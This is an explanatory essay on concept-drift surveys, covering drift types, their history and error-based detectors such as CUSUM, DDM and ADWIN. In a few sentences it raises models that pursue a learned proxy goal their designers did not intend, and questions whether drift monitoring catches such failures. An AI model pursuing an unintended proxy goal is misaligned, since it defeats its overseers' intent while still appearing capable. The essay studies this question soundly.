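# Concept drift surveys: how they frame distribution shift as change over time, and what that framing says about models whose goals fail

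## The surveys and the setting they assume

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a predictive model works on. It affects a spam filter when spammers adopt new wording, and a model that judges product quality from sensor readings when a sensor wears out. The model stays the same, but its training data no longer match the data it receives, so its predictions usually get worse. Researchers have studied the problem under this name since 1986, and since 2004 they have written a series of surveys of methods for detecting such changes and repairing the model. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2014, set out the scheme that later surveys build on.

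### Supervised learning, and what a stream adds

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input X, a list of measured features, with a label y, the true answer. In a chemical plant, X might be the sensor readings at 2 p.m. and y the verdict "good" on the product made then. Training produces a model, a function h that predicts the label from the input, written ŷ = h(X). A loss function scores the prediction against the label. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate.

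Statisticians treat examples as draws from a probability distribution p(X, y) over inputs X and labels y. It splits into two factors, p(X, y) = p(X) p(y|X), where p(X) is how often each kind of input occurs and p(y|X) is how likely each label is for a given input. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best prediction for an input is the label with the highest p(y|X). Nobody observes the distribution directly, so a learning algorithm estimates what it needs from a sample. The estimate is a good guide to later cases only if they come from the same distribution.

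Traditionally, an analyst collects a data set, trains a model on it and then uses the model. In a data stream, these stages are not separate. Examples arrive one after another with no known end, and the model must predict each example's label from its input before the label arrives. The concept is the distribution that generates the data at a given time, and concept drift is a change in that distribution over time.

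Gama and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts a stream of property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for one reader. The reader is looking for a home, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. Then the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, and the two kinds of article swap places. To use invented numbers, suppose that half the articles concern houses and half holiday homes, and that before the purchase the reader wants 90% of the house articles and 10% of the others. The best model marks every house article relevant and every holiday article irrelevant, and is wrong 10% of the time. If the purchase reverses these preferences, the same model is wrong 90% of the time. The change can be detected only from the reader's reactions, because the articles are the same as before.

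### Predict, diagnose, update

The remedy in the 2013 survey is a three-step loop. When the input X_t arrives, the current model h_t predicts ŷ_t. After some time the true label y_t arrives, and the system computes the loss from ŷ_t and y_t to diagnose its performance. It can then use the new pair to train the next model, h_{t+1} = train((X_t, y_t), h_t), or keep the current one. For the news reader, an article comes in, the model guesses, the reader opens the article or ignores it, and the system adjusts. Gama and colleagues say such a system should detect drift and adapt as soon as possible, tell drift apart from random noise, and process each example before the next one arrives, with a fixed amount of memory.

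The survey divides adaptive learning systems into four modules: memory, learning, loss estimation and change detection. The memory module determines which past examples the learner may still use and how it discards the rest. Most methods assume that recent examples are the most informative, and they often use a sliding window that keeps only the latest ones. Suppose a model predicts a reader's interests from the majority in a window of 200 property articles. If the reader switches from houses to holiday homes, the prediction changes only after about 100 more articles, because until then most of the window predates the switch. A window of 40 cuts the delay to about 20 articles, but a few untypical clicks can then make a correct model wrong. The survey describes this trade-off between speed and stability in general terms, and acknowledges that recency is a poor guide when the data are noisy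 or an old concept returns.

The learning module uses the data in memory to train a new model or update the existing one, and it may keep several models and combine their predictions by voting. Loss estimation turns the feedback into a running measure of performance. Change detection compares such a measure, or the raw data, with an earlier baseline and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain. The alarm is optional because a model that trains on every new example adapts without one, though slowly after an abrupt change.

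One of the survey's cases, a news filter that Billsus and Pazzani built in 2000, has no change detector. It combines a model of the reader's short-term interests, trained on a window of recently liked stories, with a steadier model of long-term interests. It needs no separate labeling step, because it records a story as relevant whenever the reader opens it. Clicks are a proxy for the reader's interest, and the system can score the model only against clicks.

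### How the surveys divide the field

Tsymbal (2004), in *The problem of concept drift*, grouped the early methods into those that select old examples, those that weight them, and those that combine several models. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, started from the designer's choices: what to assume about the source of the next example, which patterns of change to expect, how the learner should adapt, and what criterion to use for its settings. She noted that most methods rely on the assumption that the next example comes from the same source as the latest ones, though their inventors rarely say so.

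Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, tried to formalise the usual descriptions of drift and found that they depend on subjective thresholds and seem to assume quiet periods between drifts. They proposed measuring drift by its magnitude and duration, from which its rate and path length can be derived. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review first published in 2018, sorted 137 research articles under detection, adaptation and a new heading, "understanding", which covers when, how and where a drift occurs. They also noted that the 2014 survey had intentionally left changes in only the inputs, p(X), to other publications.

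The surveys differ most over labels. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) reviews a decade of detectors that monitor a model's performance. These are the largest group of detectors, and their main weakness is that they need quick feedback on the predictions. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) covers data streams without labels, such as those from monitoring industrial processes, and its 2024 journal version includes standardised experiments on artificial data. Bayram and colleagues had already cited a review of the unlabelled setting by Gemaque and co-authors, so Hinder and colleagues' claim that nobody had reviewed it before is too strong. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) also objected that most published algorithms depend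 on immediate labels.

The loop is still in use despite that objection. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) covers fifteen methods and gives a general algorithm for them. The algorithm trains a classifier on labelled data, predicts the label of each arriving example, and computes a drift measure. Once the measure passes a threshold, the algorithm retrains the classifier on a window of recent examples with their true labels. The survey lists the need for labels as a drawback. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) gives the most critical account of the setting as a whole.

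| Survey | Scope | Organising scheme | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsymbal | Definitions and early methods | Selecting examples, weighting them, combining models | Learners train on labelled examples |
| Žliobaitė | Learners that adapt, above all by choosing their training examples | When a learner adapts (on a trigger or continuously) and how | Arrive after each prediction |
| Gama and colleagues | Online supervised learning, mainly where p(y\|X) changes | Four modules | Arrive after the prediction; the authors acknowledge delay and cost |
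| Webb and colleagues | Definitions and measures of drift | Magnitude, duration, rate, path length | No learning loop, so no assumption about feedback |
| Lu and colleagues | 137 research articles, with data sets | Detection, understanding, adaptation | Examples come with labels; error-based detectors are the largest group |
| Bayram and colleagues | Performance-based detectors of the last decade | Hierarchy of detectors; glossary of competing terms | Needed quickly |
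| Read and Žliobaitė | Supervised learning from streams | Kinds of task, learning strategies, inherited assumptions | Automatic and prompt only in forecasting |
| Hinder and colleagues | Streams without labels | Detecting, locating and explaining drift | None |
| Lukats and colleagues | Fully unsupervised detectors | Benchmark on real-world streams | None |
| Khan and Sadaoui | Fifteen detectors | Process control, windows, ensembles | Required |

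### Where the framing came from

The idea that shift happens at some moment, and that a running check can catch it, draws heavily on factory quality control. In continuous manufacturing, inspectors commonly use control charts to follow the share of defective items, and they intervene when it rises beyond what chance would explain. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test of 1954 adds up small deviations, so that a slight but lasting deterioration also sets off an alarm. Drift researchers put the model in the place of the production line and counted a wrong prediction as a defective item. Gama and colleagues describe the method as treating learning itself as a process, with the states "in control", "warning" and "out of control". An inspector can examine an item soon after it leaves the line and knows what a good one looks like, but a drift detector depends on correct labels arriving soon after the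 predictions.

The other half came from early learning systems with limited memory. Žliobaitė credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger, whose 1986 system STAGGER learned incrementally from noisy data, keeping one example in memory at a time. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA systems, described in 1996, kept a window of recent examples, learning from each example as it entered and forgetting it as it left. FLORA2 adjusted the window's size based on the model's accuracy and coverage, and later versions handled recurring concepts and noise. In this tradition, a system copes with change mostly by choosing which past data to keep using.

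Strict computing limits became part of concept drift research only after the field had begun. Žliobaitė and Read (2023), in *A Historical Context for Data Streams*, trace the rule that an algorithm may look at each example only once to the software engineering of the 1960s, when Conway proposed building COBOL compilers from modules that pass data in one direction. By their account, early drift research focused on learning accurately from limited information. In 2001 Hulten and co-authors tied drift to very large data, and in 2003 Domingos and Hulten set out requirements for mining massive streams: constant time per record, fixed memory, a single scan, and a usable model at any point. Žliobaitė and Read consider the single scan to have been desirable but not strictly necessary.

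### Assumptions under dispute

Žliobaitė, who also co-wrote the 2014 survey, and Jesse Read call parts of this setting unrealistic. They listed common assumptions: that predictions are due at once, that labels always arrive, that the system cannot store past examples, that every example must trigger an update, that someone needs to know when drift occurs, and that examples are independent of one another. They then informally asked contacts in banking, finance, energy and medicine how well these assumptions match practice, but their case rests mainly on their own arguments.

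Read and Žliobaitė argue that labels arrive automatically, rapidly and fully reliably only in forecasting, where the true value can be observed once the predicted time arrives. The 2013 survey had already hinted at this by remarking that easy feedback would remove the need for automated predictions. Clicks in the news filter also arrive automatically, but they are hardly the full and reliable labels that the standard setting assumes, because they cover only the stories the reader opened and give no certain information about the others.

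They object to constant updating partly for practical reasons. A device that can store a model can almost certainly store some examples too, and once a model has seen a thousand examples, the next one adds little and can wait. They also object for safety reasons, citing Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down hours after launch. On their account, its online algorithm had rapidly absorbed its users' inappropriate comments. They prefer reliable models that are trained offline and replaced when there is reason to, with alerts to tell people about abrupt changes.

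Read and Žliobaitė also criticize the evidence, since many papers test on synthetic data or on old, fixed data sets. Two common benchmarks, CoverType and PokerHand, have no natural time order, so any change over time in them comes from how someone arranged the rows. Read and Žliobaitė find very little work showing what kinds of drift occur in practice, and they suspect that most streams are stable or nearly so. That would weaken the case for elaborate automatic adaptation, but the lack of data makes their suspicion hard to confirm. They think the learning task that most closely matches the classic assumptions is reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives feedback on its actions, but stream researchers have mostly neglected it.

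Even when all the assumptions hold, the loop measures how well predictions agree with labels and responds when that agreement falls. A model can also fail by remaining capable but pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. The drift surveys are not about goals. They treat shift as a change over time that monitoring and updating can handle, and how far that view helps with this kind of failure is still to be argued.

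## Drift defined as a change between two moments

When the news reader bought a house, the right answers changed and the articles did not. Other streams change in other ways, and Gama and colleagues cover them all with one formula. Concept drift occurs between times t0 and t1 if

∃X: p_t0(X, y) ≠ p_t1(X, y)

Drift has occurred between t0 and t1 if, for at least one input X, the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between the two times. The difference can be any size, so a change in one rare kind of article is enough. A stream that most people would call stable may still drift by this definition.

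Because p(X, y) = p(X) p(y|X), the change must lie in p(X) (the distribution of inputs), in p(y|X) (the right answers for given inputs), or in both. For practical purposes, Gama and colleagues ask whether p(y|X) has changed in a way that affects the decision, and whether p(X) has changed, which is the only change detectable without labels. The joint distribution also factors as p(y) p(X|y), where p(y), the class prior, is the overall share of each label, and p(X|y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label.

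### Real, virtual, population and prior drift

The property-news example includes a case of each kind, and the first row of the table below repeats its starting figures. Gama and colleagues describe three events that could disturb this stream, but the figures given here for those events are invented.

The purchase of the house reverses the reader's preferences. This changes p(y|X) and is real drift.

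A new editor changes the writing style, but the reader's interests stay the same. Gama and colleagues call this population drift, because the articles now come from a different population than the training data did. Suppose the new editor uses the word "residence" in 40% of house articles, and the old editor never used it. The model marks any article with this unknown word irrelevant. A fifth of the stream now contains the word, and the model is wrong on 90% of that fifth and 10% of the rest, so its total error rises to 26%.

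A housing crisis brings more articles on houses and fewer on holiday homes, so articles on houses make up 80% of the stream. The share of relevant articles rises from 50% to 74%, which is drift in the class prior, but the model's error stays at 10%.

| Event | House articles in the stream | Relevant among house articles | Relevant among holiday articles | Relevant overall | Error of the old model |
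|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| New editor | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Housing crisis | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| House purchase | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Virtual drift is a change in p(X) that leaves p(y|X) unchanged. The new editor and the crisis both fit that description, but one nearly triples the error and the other doesn't affect it. The purchase increases the error most, yet it changes neither the mix of articles nor the overall share of relevant ones, so detecting it requires matching each label to its article.

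Real drift does not always require a new model either. If the reader tires of houses and wants 60% of house articles instead of 90%, p(y|X) has changed and the error rises to 25%. The old model is still the best, because most house articles remain relevant. Gama and colleagues therefore say that only changes affecting the decision require adaptation.

Changes in the class prior are harder to categorize than the news example suggests, because they can also change p(y|X). Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients with flu cough, and 10% of the others do (invented numbers again). If 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 32% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when half of them have it, the chance is 90%. Flu causes the same symptoms as before, but the best guess for a coughing patient has changed from "no flu" to "flu". *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres,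 Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. When the classes go from equally common to a ratio of 80 to 20, the best dividing line between them moves.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) nevertheless classifies changes in the prior as virtual drift, where the decision boundary "stays valid". That is true for the news reader but not for the clinic. The paper is right, though, that accuracy depends on the class balance, so accuracy can change when the classifier has not. A fraud filter that correctly classifies 99% of honest payments and 60% of fraudulent ones is 98.6% accurate when 1% of payments are fraudulent, and 95.1% accurate when 10% are.

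### What "virtual" has meant

The 2013 survey records several incompatible uses of "virtual drift". Tsymbal used it for a change in the data distribution that moves the decision boundary, whereas Delany and co-authors used it for drift that does not affect the target concept. Other authors used "temporary drift", "sampling shift" and "feature change" for similar ideas. Gama and colleagues defined virtual drift as a change in p(X), and most later work follows them, but the confusion persists. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes researchers for using "concept drift" and "data drift" interchangeably. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift by a change in p(X|y) instead of p(y|X), which would make the flu epidemic virtual drift, although it is real drift under the 2013 definition.

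Even with an agreed definition, authors classify the same kind of event differently. Khan and Sadaoui give fraudsters changing tactics as an example of virtual drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* has a nearly identical example, a newly invented form of fraud, and counts it as a change in p(y|X) for the payments concerned. The correct classification depends on whether honest customers used to make payments that looked like the new frauds.

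The oldest meaning in the survey's list differs from all of these because it places the drift in the learner. In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat reserved "real" drift for changes in the world, such as what counts as a fancy skirt or as conservatism. They wrote that virtual drift occurs "in the computer model reflecting this reality". It arises when the recorded features leave out something relevant, when the training examples come in a skewed order, or when a learner that explores by itself has not come across all reasonable examples. They had in mind a robot crossing unfamiliar country, which needs different rules for growing a palm tree in Africa and on the Arctic Circle because the two places differ, though neither has changed and the robot has seen only one of them.

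Widmer and Kubat admitted that the two types are not always clearly separable, and their system FLORA3 treated both the same way, by relying on recent examples and dropping old ones. This makes sense for a skirt that has gone out of fashion, but for the robot it discards rules that are still correct where it came from, though FLORA3 also stored old hypotheses and tried them again when it detected possible drift. Later definitions in terms of p(X) turned Widmer and Kubat's idea into a change in the stream, which leaves out cases where the data are incomplete but p(X) stays the same.

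### Patterns and measures of change

Surveys also sort drift by its course over time. Gama and colleagues give these patterns:

- Sudden drift: a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration.
- Incremental drift: a sensor slowly wears out, passing through many intermediate states.
- Gradual drift: a reader moves from houses to holiday homes but keeps returning to the old interest for a while.
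- Recurring drift: an old concept comes back, as in fashion.

An outlier, a single odd example, is not drift and needs no adaptation.

Webb and colleagues add the blip, a short run of examples from a different concept. Their example is an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, the discount day that follows Thanksgiving weekend. A learner that adapts to the blip and cannot restore its old model on Tuesday performs worse afterward. Some researchers doubt that a blip should count as drift.

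Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) makes the usual distinction, that in gradual drift two concepts coexist for a time while examples from the new one become more frequent, whereas in incremental drift a single concept evolves. But a reader who is in the old mood for half the articles and the new mood for the other half wants 50% of the house articles, and so does a reader whose taste has moved halfway. If the mood varies at random from article to article, the two streams have the same distribution at that moment. They can be told apart only if each mood lasts for a while. Webb and colleagues use "gradual" to mean that the change in any short period stays below a chosen limit, and they call the mixture of two concepts probabilistic drift.

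The same 2026 framework gives each drift a start, an end and a width, the number of examples between them, and requires the distributions at start and end to differ. A comparison of two endpoints cannot register a change that reverses itself in between. The measures in *Characterizing Concept Drift* address this. They need a distance D between the concepts at two times, and Webb and colleagues leave its choice open because the best one may vary between fields. For a drift from time t to time u they define:

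- Magnitude: D(t, u), the distance between the first concept and the last.
- Duration: u − t.
- Path length: the sum of the distances over ever smaller steps from t to u, which is the total distance covered.
- Rate: how fast the concept moves at a given moment. The average rate is path length divided by duration.

Suppose the share of house articles a reader wants falls from 90% to 10% over 40 days, while the share for holiday homes moves the opposite way. Distance is measured in percentage points. If the fall is steady, the magnitude and path length are both 80 points, and the average rate is 2 points a day. If the share falls to 10%, climbs back to 50% and falls to 10% again within the 40 days, the magnitude is still 80 points, but the path length is 160 and the average rate is 4 points a day. If the share instead falls to 10% and returns to 90%, the magnitude is zero and the path length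 is again 160. Under the two-moment definition, there was then no drift between day 0 and day 40, although the old model was wrong nine times out of ten in the middle of that period.

These measures describe a process whose distribution is known. Webb and colleagues concede that estimating the distributions at each moment will often be infeasible with real data, and they tested the measures only on artificial streams. Read and Žliobaitė go further and say that detecting a change in an unknown distribution is often subjective.

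### Hard cases

Researchers disagree on whether seasonal changes in weather are drift. Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift, and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the similar example of public transport use on weekdays and weekends. Khan and Sadaoui treat the arrival of winter data as virtual drift. Read and Žliobaitė define drift as an *unforeseeable* change, so for them hotter summers and cooler winters are part of the concept.

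Much of the dispute is about which inputs the model receives. Widmer and Kubat note that what counts as "nice weather" varies with the season. Suppose 12 degrees is nice in January but poor in July. If a model receives only the temperature, the right answer for 12 degrees changes during each year, which is real drift. If it also receives the month, the right answer for "12 degrees, January" never changes, and only p(X) moves. Either way, a model trained only on July data will fail in January. Foreseeability is also an unreliable test of drift because it depends on the observer. Read and Žliobaitė themselves say that a trend that now looks predictable will probably break its pattern in the long run, and that it is then drift.

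The day after a warm day is usually warm too. Read and Žliobaitė separate this temporal dependence from drift, because a warm week is not a change of concept if the rule linking one day to the next is fixed. A model that ignores the dependence can still do badly during that week.

Conversely, a stationary process can produce a stream whose labeling rule keeps changing. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, construct a stream in which a hidden rule assigns the labels and a random new rule replaces it after every N examples. Before the stream starts, each rule is as likely to apply at one time as at another, so the process is stationary, meaning its distribution does not depend on time. Yet within a single run, a model that has learned the old rule perfectly does no better on average than a coin toss under the next one.

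Their simpler example is a signal that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random time. The chance of +1 is one half at every moment, but every run contains a jump. Hinder and colleagues conclude that, for dependent data, drift is not the same as non-stationarity, whereas Read and Žliobaitė had equated the two. The counterexamples are convincing because an operator has only one stream and cannot average over runs that did not happen. They also show that p_t in the basic definition can mean either the distribution over all possible histories or the distribution given the history that has occurred, and only the second changes in this example.

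The 2023 survey by Hinder and colleagues includes the times of observation in its definition of drift. A drift process has a data distribution for every moment and a distribution P_T over the times at which examples arrive. It has drift only if two times drawn from P_T have a positive chance of differing in their data distributions. Suppose a sensor goes wrong for ten seconds at 3:20 a.m. A stream with a reading every second has drift, but a stream with readings only on the hour does not, because the fault never affects its data. A model using the hourly stream cannot fail because of the fault, since it makes no prediction while the fault lasts.

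With this definition, Hinder and colleagues show that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between data and time, so knowing when an example arrived gives you some information about its contents. Real drift then means that the arrival time still gives you information about the label once you know the input. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses the same definition as a basis for explaining drift.

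A hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients and lends it to a hospital across town that afternoon. Neither hospital's patients have changed, so neither stream drifts. But if the second hospital has the flu ward, a cough there may indicate flu with a probability of 90% instead of 32%, and the model will misdiagnose from the first patient. We can fit this case to the drift definition by following the model instead of the hospital, since the patients the model sees change when it moves, but the time index then represents a difference between places. Hinder and colleagues' survey mentions that systems that learn from data at several locations must deal with the same kind of difference.

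A model can fail on an input that was always possible but absent from its training data. Suppose one article in 100,000 has always concerned houseboats. A training set of 10,000 articles then has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the model's answer for houseboats is whatever its learning algorithm happens to produce for unfamiliar inputs. When the first houseboat article arrives, the model may be wrong with full confidence, even though p(X) and p(y|X) have not changed. Widmer and Kubat's virtual drift includes this case because the learner's evidence was incomplete, but the modern definition excludes it.

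*Characterizing Concept Drift* reports experiments on artificial data streams in which each input had five features with three possible values. Each of the 243 combinations had one fixed label, so a perfect model would make no errors. After 100,000 examples from an unchanging distribution, the decision-tree learners still made mistakes on combinations that chance had made rare. Webb and colleagues then changed only the input distribution, p(X). The error jumped at first, but some tree learners ended up with lower error than without drift, because the change made some rare combinations common enough to learn. In a longer run with one such learner and 1,000 pairs of streams, the learner did better with a large drift in 126 pairs, better without drift in 75, and equally well in the rest. Webb and colleagues call these results preliminary. Even so, the learners had failed to learn some combinations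 before the drift, and the drift only made those failures visible.

An observer of the stream can hardly tell a rare old input from a new one. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) criticizes the literature for treating virtual drift superficially and divides it into a "zoom-in" form, where the stream concentrates on part of the familiar inputs, and an "expansionary" form, where inputs arrive from a previously unseen region. The new editor's "residence" articles are expansionary drift, since their probability rose from zero to 20%. A first houseboat, which is a rare old input, looks the same to the model. Read and Žliobaitė acknowledge the problem when they discuss a self-driving car that encounters novel weather, and they leave open whether this is a change of concept or just a new observation.

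### Shift without a clock

A neighbouring field defines the problem as a single comparison that covers all five cases. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, use "dataset shift" for any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between the training and test stages. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write this as P_tr(y, x) ≠ P_tst(y, x). The training and test data may come from different years, hospitals or collection methods. The causes they list include biased sampling, such as surveying students because they are easy to reach, and a change of environment in either time or space. The hospital move is therefore an ordinary case of dataset shift, and there is no need to track the model from place to place. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* also compares a source and a target distribution, and warns that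 learning a robust classifier is impossible without assumptions about how the two are related.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also ask whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so they look for changes in p(y) and p(x|y). When the inputs determine the label, they look for changes in p(x) and p(y|x). Webb and colleagues reject causal direction as a condition for naming a drift, because real tasks usually mix both directions. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) object that most definitions do not specify which part of the data-generating process changed. For example, a coughing patient may be more likely to have flu because flu has spread, or because a new strain causes more coughing. Both change p(y|x), but they call for different corrections. In simulations, Barboza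 and colleagues found that drifts with different causes left distinct patterns in the data.

The drift definition adds a sequence of moments between the two data sets being compared, so a change has a rate. In the steady 40-day slide, the old model's error has risen from 10% to 30% by day 10 and reaches 90% only on day 40, so someone who checks it then has a month to act. The moments also have an order, which is a reason to prefer recent examples, and earlier concepts can return, which is a reason to keep old models. Comparing only a training set and a test set shows a single jump and gives no warning. These advantages depend on the kind of change, though. A sudden drift has no useful rate, and a concept that appears for the first time has no old model to bring back.

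The houseboat error is not drift, because the distribution did not change over time. It is not dataset shift either, as long as the training and test data come from the same distribution. The error occurred because 10,000 examples were too few to show the model everything in that distribution. Both definitions compare distributions of data and do not refer to what the model has learned. The drift definition also does not distinguish changes in the world from self-induced drift, which the model causes by its own predictions. If a model has learned a proxy goal that differs from the intended one only in rare situations, the first such situation can arise while p(X, y) is exactly as it was during training.

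## Detecting drift from a model's errors

Most drift detectors receive only the loss from each prediction, usually 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, and not the articles, payments or sensor readings the model was given. They differ in how many past losses they keep and how far new losses can depart from them before the detector raises an alarm. The example used here for all of them is an invented model that is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 examples, after which its error rate jumps to 30%. The calculations assume that errors arrive exactly at the average rate. Real errors come at irregular intervals, so a real alarm would come somewhat earlier or later.

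### Running sums

CUSUM, Page's cumulative-sum test, keeps a single number g, which starts at zero. For each new value x_t it computes

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − δ)

The test raises an alarm when its running sum g_t exceeds a threshold λ, and then resets the sum to zero. While nothing is wrong, x_t should average zero, and δ is the size of change the user will tolerate. For a model with a normal error rate of 0.10, x_t can be the error (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct prediction) minus 0.10. With δ = 0.05, each mistake adds 0.85 to the sum and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15.

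With δ = 0.05 and an error rate of 10%, the sum loses 0.05 per example on average. The maximum in the formula stops it from falling below zero, so a long period with few errors does not offset later mistakes. At an error rate of 30%, the sum gains 0.15 per example, and with λ = 10 the alarm comes after 67 examples. If the user raises δ to 0.10, it takes 101. With δ = 0.05, a rise from 10% to 12% would not accumulate, because the sum would still lose 0.03 per example.

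This version of CUSUM needs to know the normal error rate. The Page-Hinkley test estimates it from the stream:

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed from t = 1 to T

Here x_t is the plain error and x̄_t is the average of all errors up to example t. The test also stores the lowest value of m so far and raises an alarm when m_T is more than λ above it. Gama and colleagues print the formula with x̄_T, the average at the latest moment, in every term. Taken literally, that version can never raise an alarm, because differences from an overall average add up to zero, leaving m_T = −δT, which only falls. The test works if it compares each error with the average at the time that error arrived.

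With the same settings as before, Page-Hinkley takes 70 examples to detect the drift instead of 67. It is slightly slower because the new errors also raise the average, from 10% to 11.3% by the time of the alarm. The effect is larger in a slow drift, since the average has more time to rise with the errors.

### The control chart

Gama and co-authors published the Drift Detection Method, DDM, in 2004. It applies the factory control chart to a learning model. After i examples it computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation

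σ_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

which measures how far chance alone would typically move the rate. DDM remembers the values p_min and σ_min from the moment when p_i + σ_i was lowest, which is the model's best performance so far. It is in the warning state when p_i + σ_i reaches p_min + 2σ_min, and it raises an alarm at p_min + 3σ_min.

In the example, p_min is 0.10 and σ_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.00949. The warning level is therefore 11.897% and the alarm level 12.846%. After n examples at the new rate, the model has made 100 + 0.3n errors in 1,000 + n predictions.

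| Examples since the jump | Errors so far | p | σ | p + σ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10.000% | 0.949% | 10.949% | In control |
| 50 | 115 of 1,050 | 10.952% | 0.964% | 11.916% | Warning |
| 104 | 131.2 of 1,104 | 11.884% | 0.974% | 12.858% | Alarm |

The sum crosses the warning level after 49 examples and the alarm level after 104. Gama and colleagues suggest using the gap between the two, here 55 examples, as a measure of how fast the concept is changing. In the warning state, the detector needs more examples to tell whether the concept has drifted, since noise or a small weakness in the model can also cause a warning.

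When the alarm comes, the model has been wrong 30% of the time for 104 examples, yet the rate DDM calculates is still below 12%, because it averages over the model's whole history. A longer history delays the alarm further. If the model had run for 10,000 examples at 10% before the jump, the alarm would take 308 examples. But a long history also makes DDM sensitive to small changes. A rise from 10% to 12% after 1,000 examples never triggers the alarm, while the same rise after 10,000 does, about 4,800 examples later. A successor called RDDM discards old examples to limit the delay. EDDM, another variant, tracks the average number of examples between two mistakes, which in this case would shrink from 10 to about 3. It was designed for gradual changes, but Khan and Sadaoui note that its sensitivity to noise makes it more prone to false alarms.

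The survey gives the two lines confidence levels of 95% and 99%. Those levels apply to a single comparison, but DDM makes one after every example, always against the lowest error level so far, so the chance of a false alarm over a long run is higher than 1%. Accurate models can also set off false alarms early on. A spam filter that is wrong 2% of the time has a 55% chance of getting its first 30 messages right. If it does, p_min and σ_min are both zero, and its next mistake raises an alarm. Implementations therefore let the user set how many examples must pass before testing begins, and the right number depends on the model.

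### ADWIN's two windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, has no fixed reference period. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from guessing the time-scale of a change, and they claimed guarantees in the form of bounds on false positives and false negatives. ADWIN keeps a window W of recent values between 0 and 1, such as errors. It considers the ways of cutting W into an older part W0 and a newer part W1, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than

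ε_cut = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) )

it drops the older part and reports a change. Here |W| is the number of values in the window, m depends on the sizes of the two parts, and δ is a confidence setting, unrelated to the tolerance in CUSUM. A smaller δ makes the test stricter. ADWIN compresses the window into summary counts, so its memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

Gama and colleagues define m as the harmonic mean of the two sizes, 2/(1/|W0| + 1/|W1|), but the 2 in the numerator appears to be a mistake. The threshold is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average strays far from its expected value. For two samples from the same source, the chance that their averages differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2ε²/(1/|W0| + 1/|W1|)). If m is 1/(1/|W0| + 1/|W1|), the chance of a false cut at any one place in the window is at most δ/(2|W|), so the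 chance of a false cut anywhere in the window stays below δ. If m is twice as large, the bounds for the separate places can add up to more than 1, in which case they don't limit the chance of a false cut.

In the example, with δ = 0.002 and the version of m with a 1 in the numerator, m = 1/(1/1,000 + 1/100) = 90.9 after 100 examples at the new rate, and ε_cut = √(14.60/181.8) = 0.283. The averages of the two parts differ by 0.20, which is below this threshold, so ADWIN does nothing. After 226 examples, m is 184.3 and ε_cut is √(14.71/368.7) = 0.1998. The difference now exceeds the threshold, so ADWIN discards the 1,000 old values. The remaining values all come from the new concept, so their average gives its error rate of 30%, which DDM's overall average does not.

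The survey also gives 0.2 as the suggested default for δ. A guarantee at that level would permit a false alarm on one example in five, although actual false alarms are much rarer because Hoeffding's bound is loose. The later experiments in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tried only values between 0.0001 and 0.01. The choices matter a good deal for the delay:

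| | δ = 0.002 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| m with 1 in the numerator | 226 examples | 144 examples |
| m with 2 in the numerator, as in the survey | 101 examples | 67 examples |

ADWIN is slower than DDM here, but its delay hardly depends on the model's past. With 10,000 good examples before the jump instead of 1,000, ADWIN detects the jump after 215 examples and DDM after 308. ADWIN's guarantee assumes that the values are independent, which fails when mistakes cluster, as a weather model's do during an unusual week.

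### False alarms and detection delay

A detector's threshold affects both how often it raises false alarms, when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, the number of examples between a change and the alarm. If DDM raised its alarm at the warning level, the delay in the example would fall from 104 to 49, but ordinary fluctuations would trigger the alarm far more often. A high threshold makes sense when retraining after each alarm is expensive, unless the model's mistakes are serious enough to justify a lower one.

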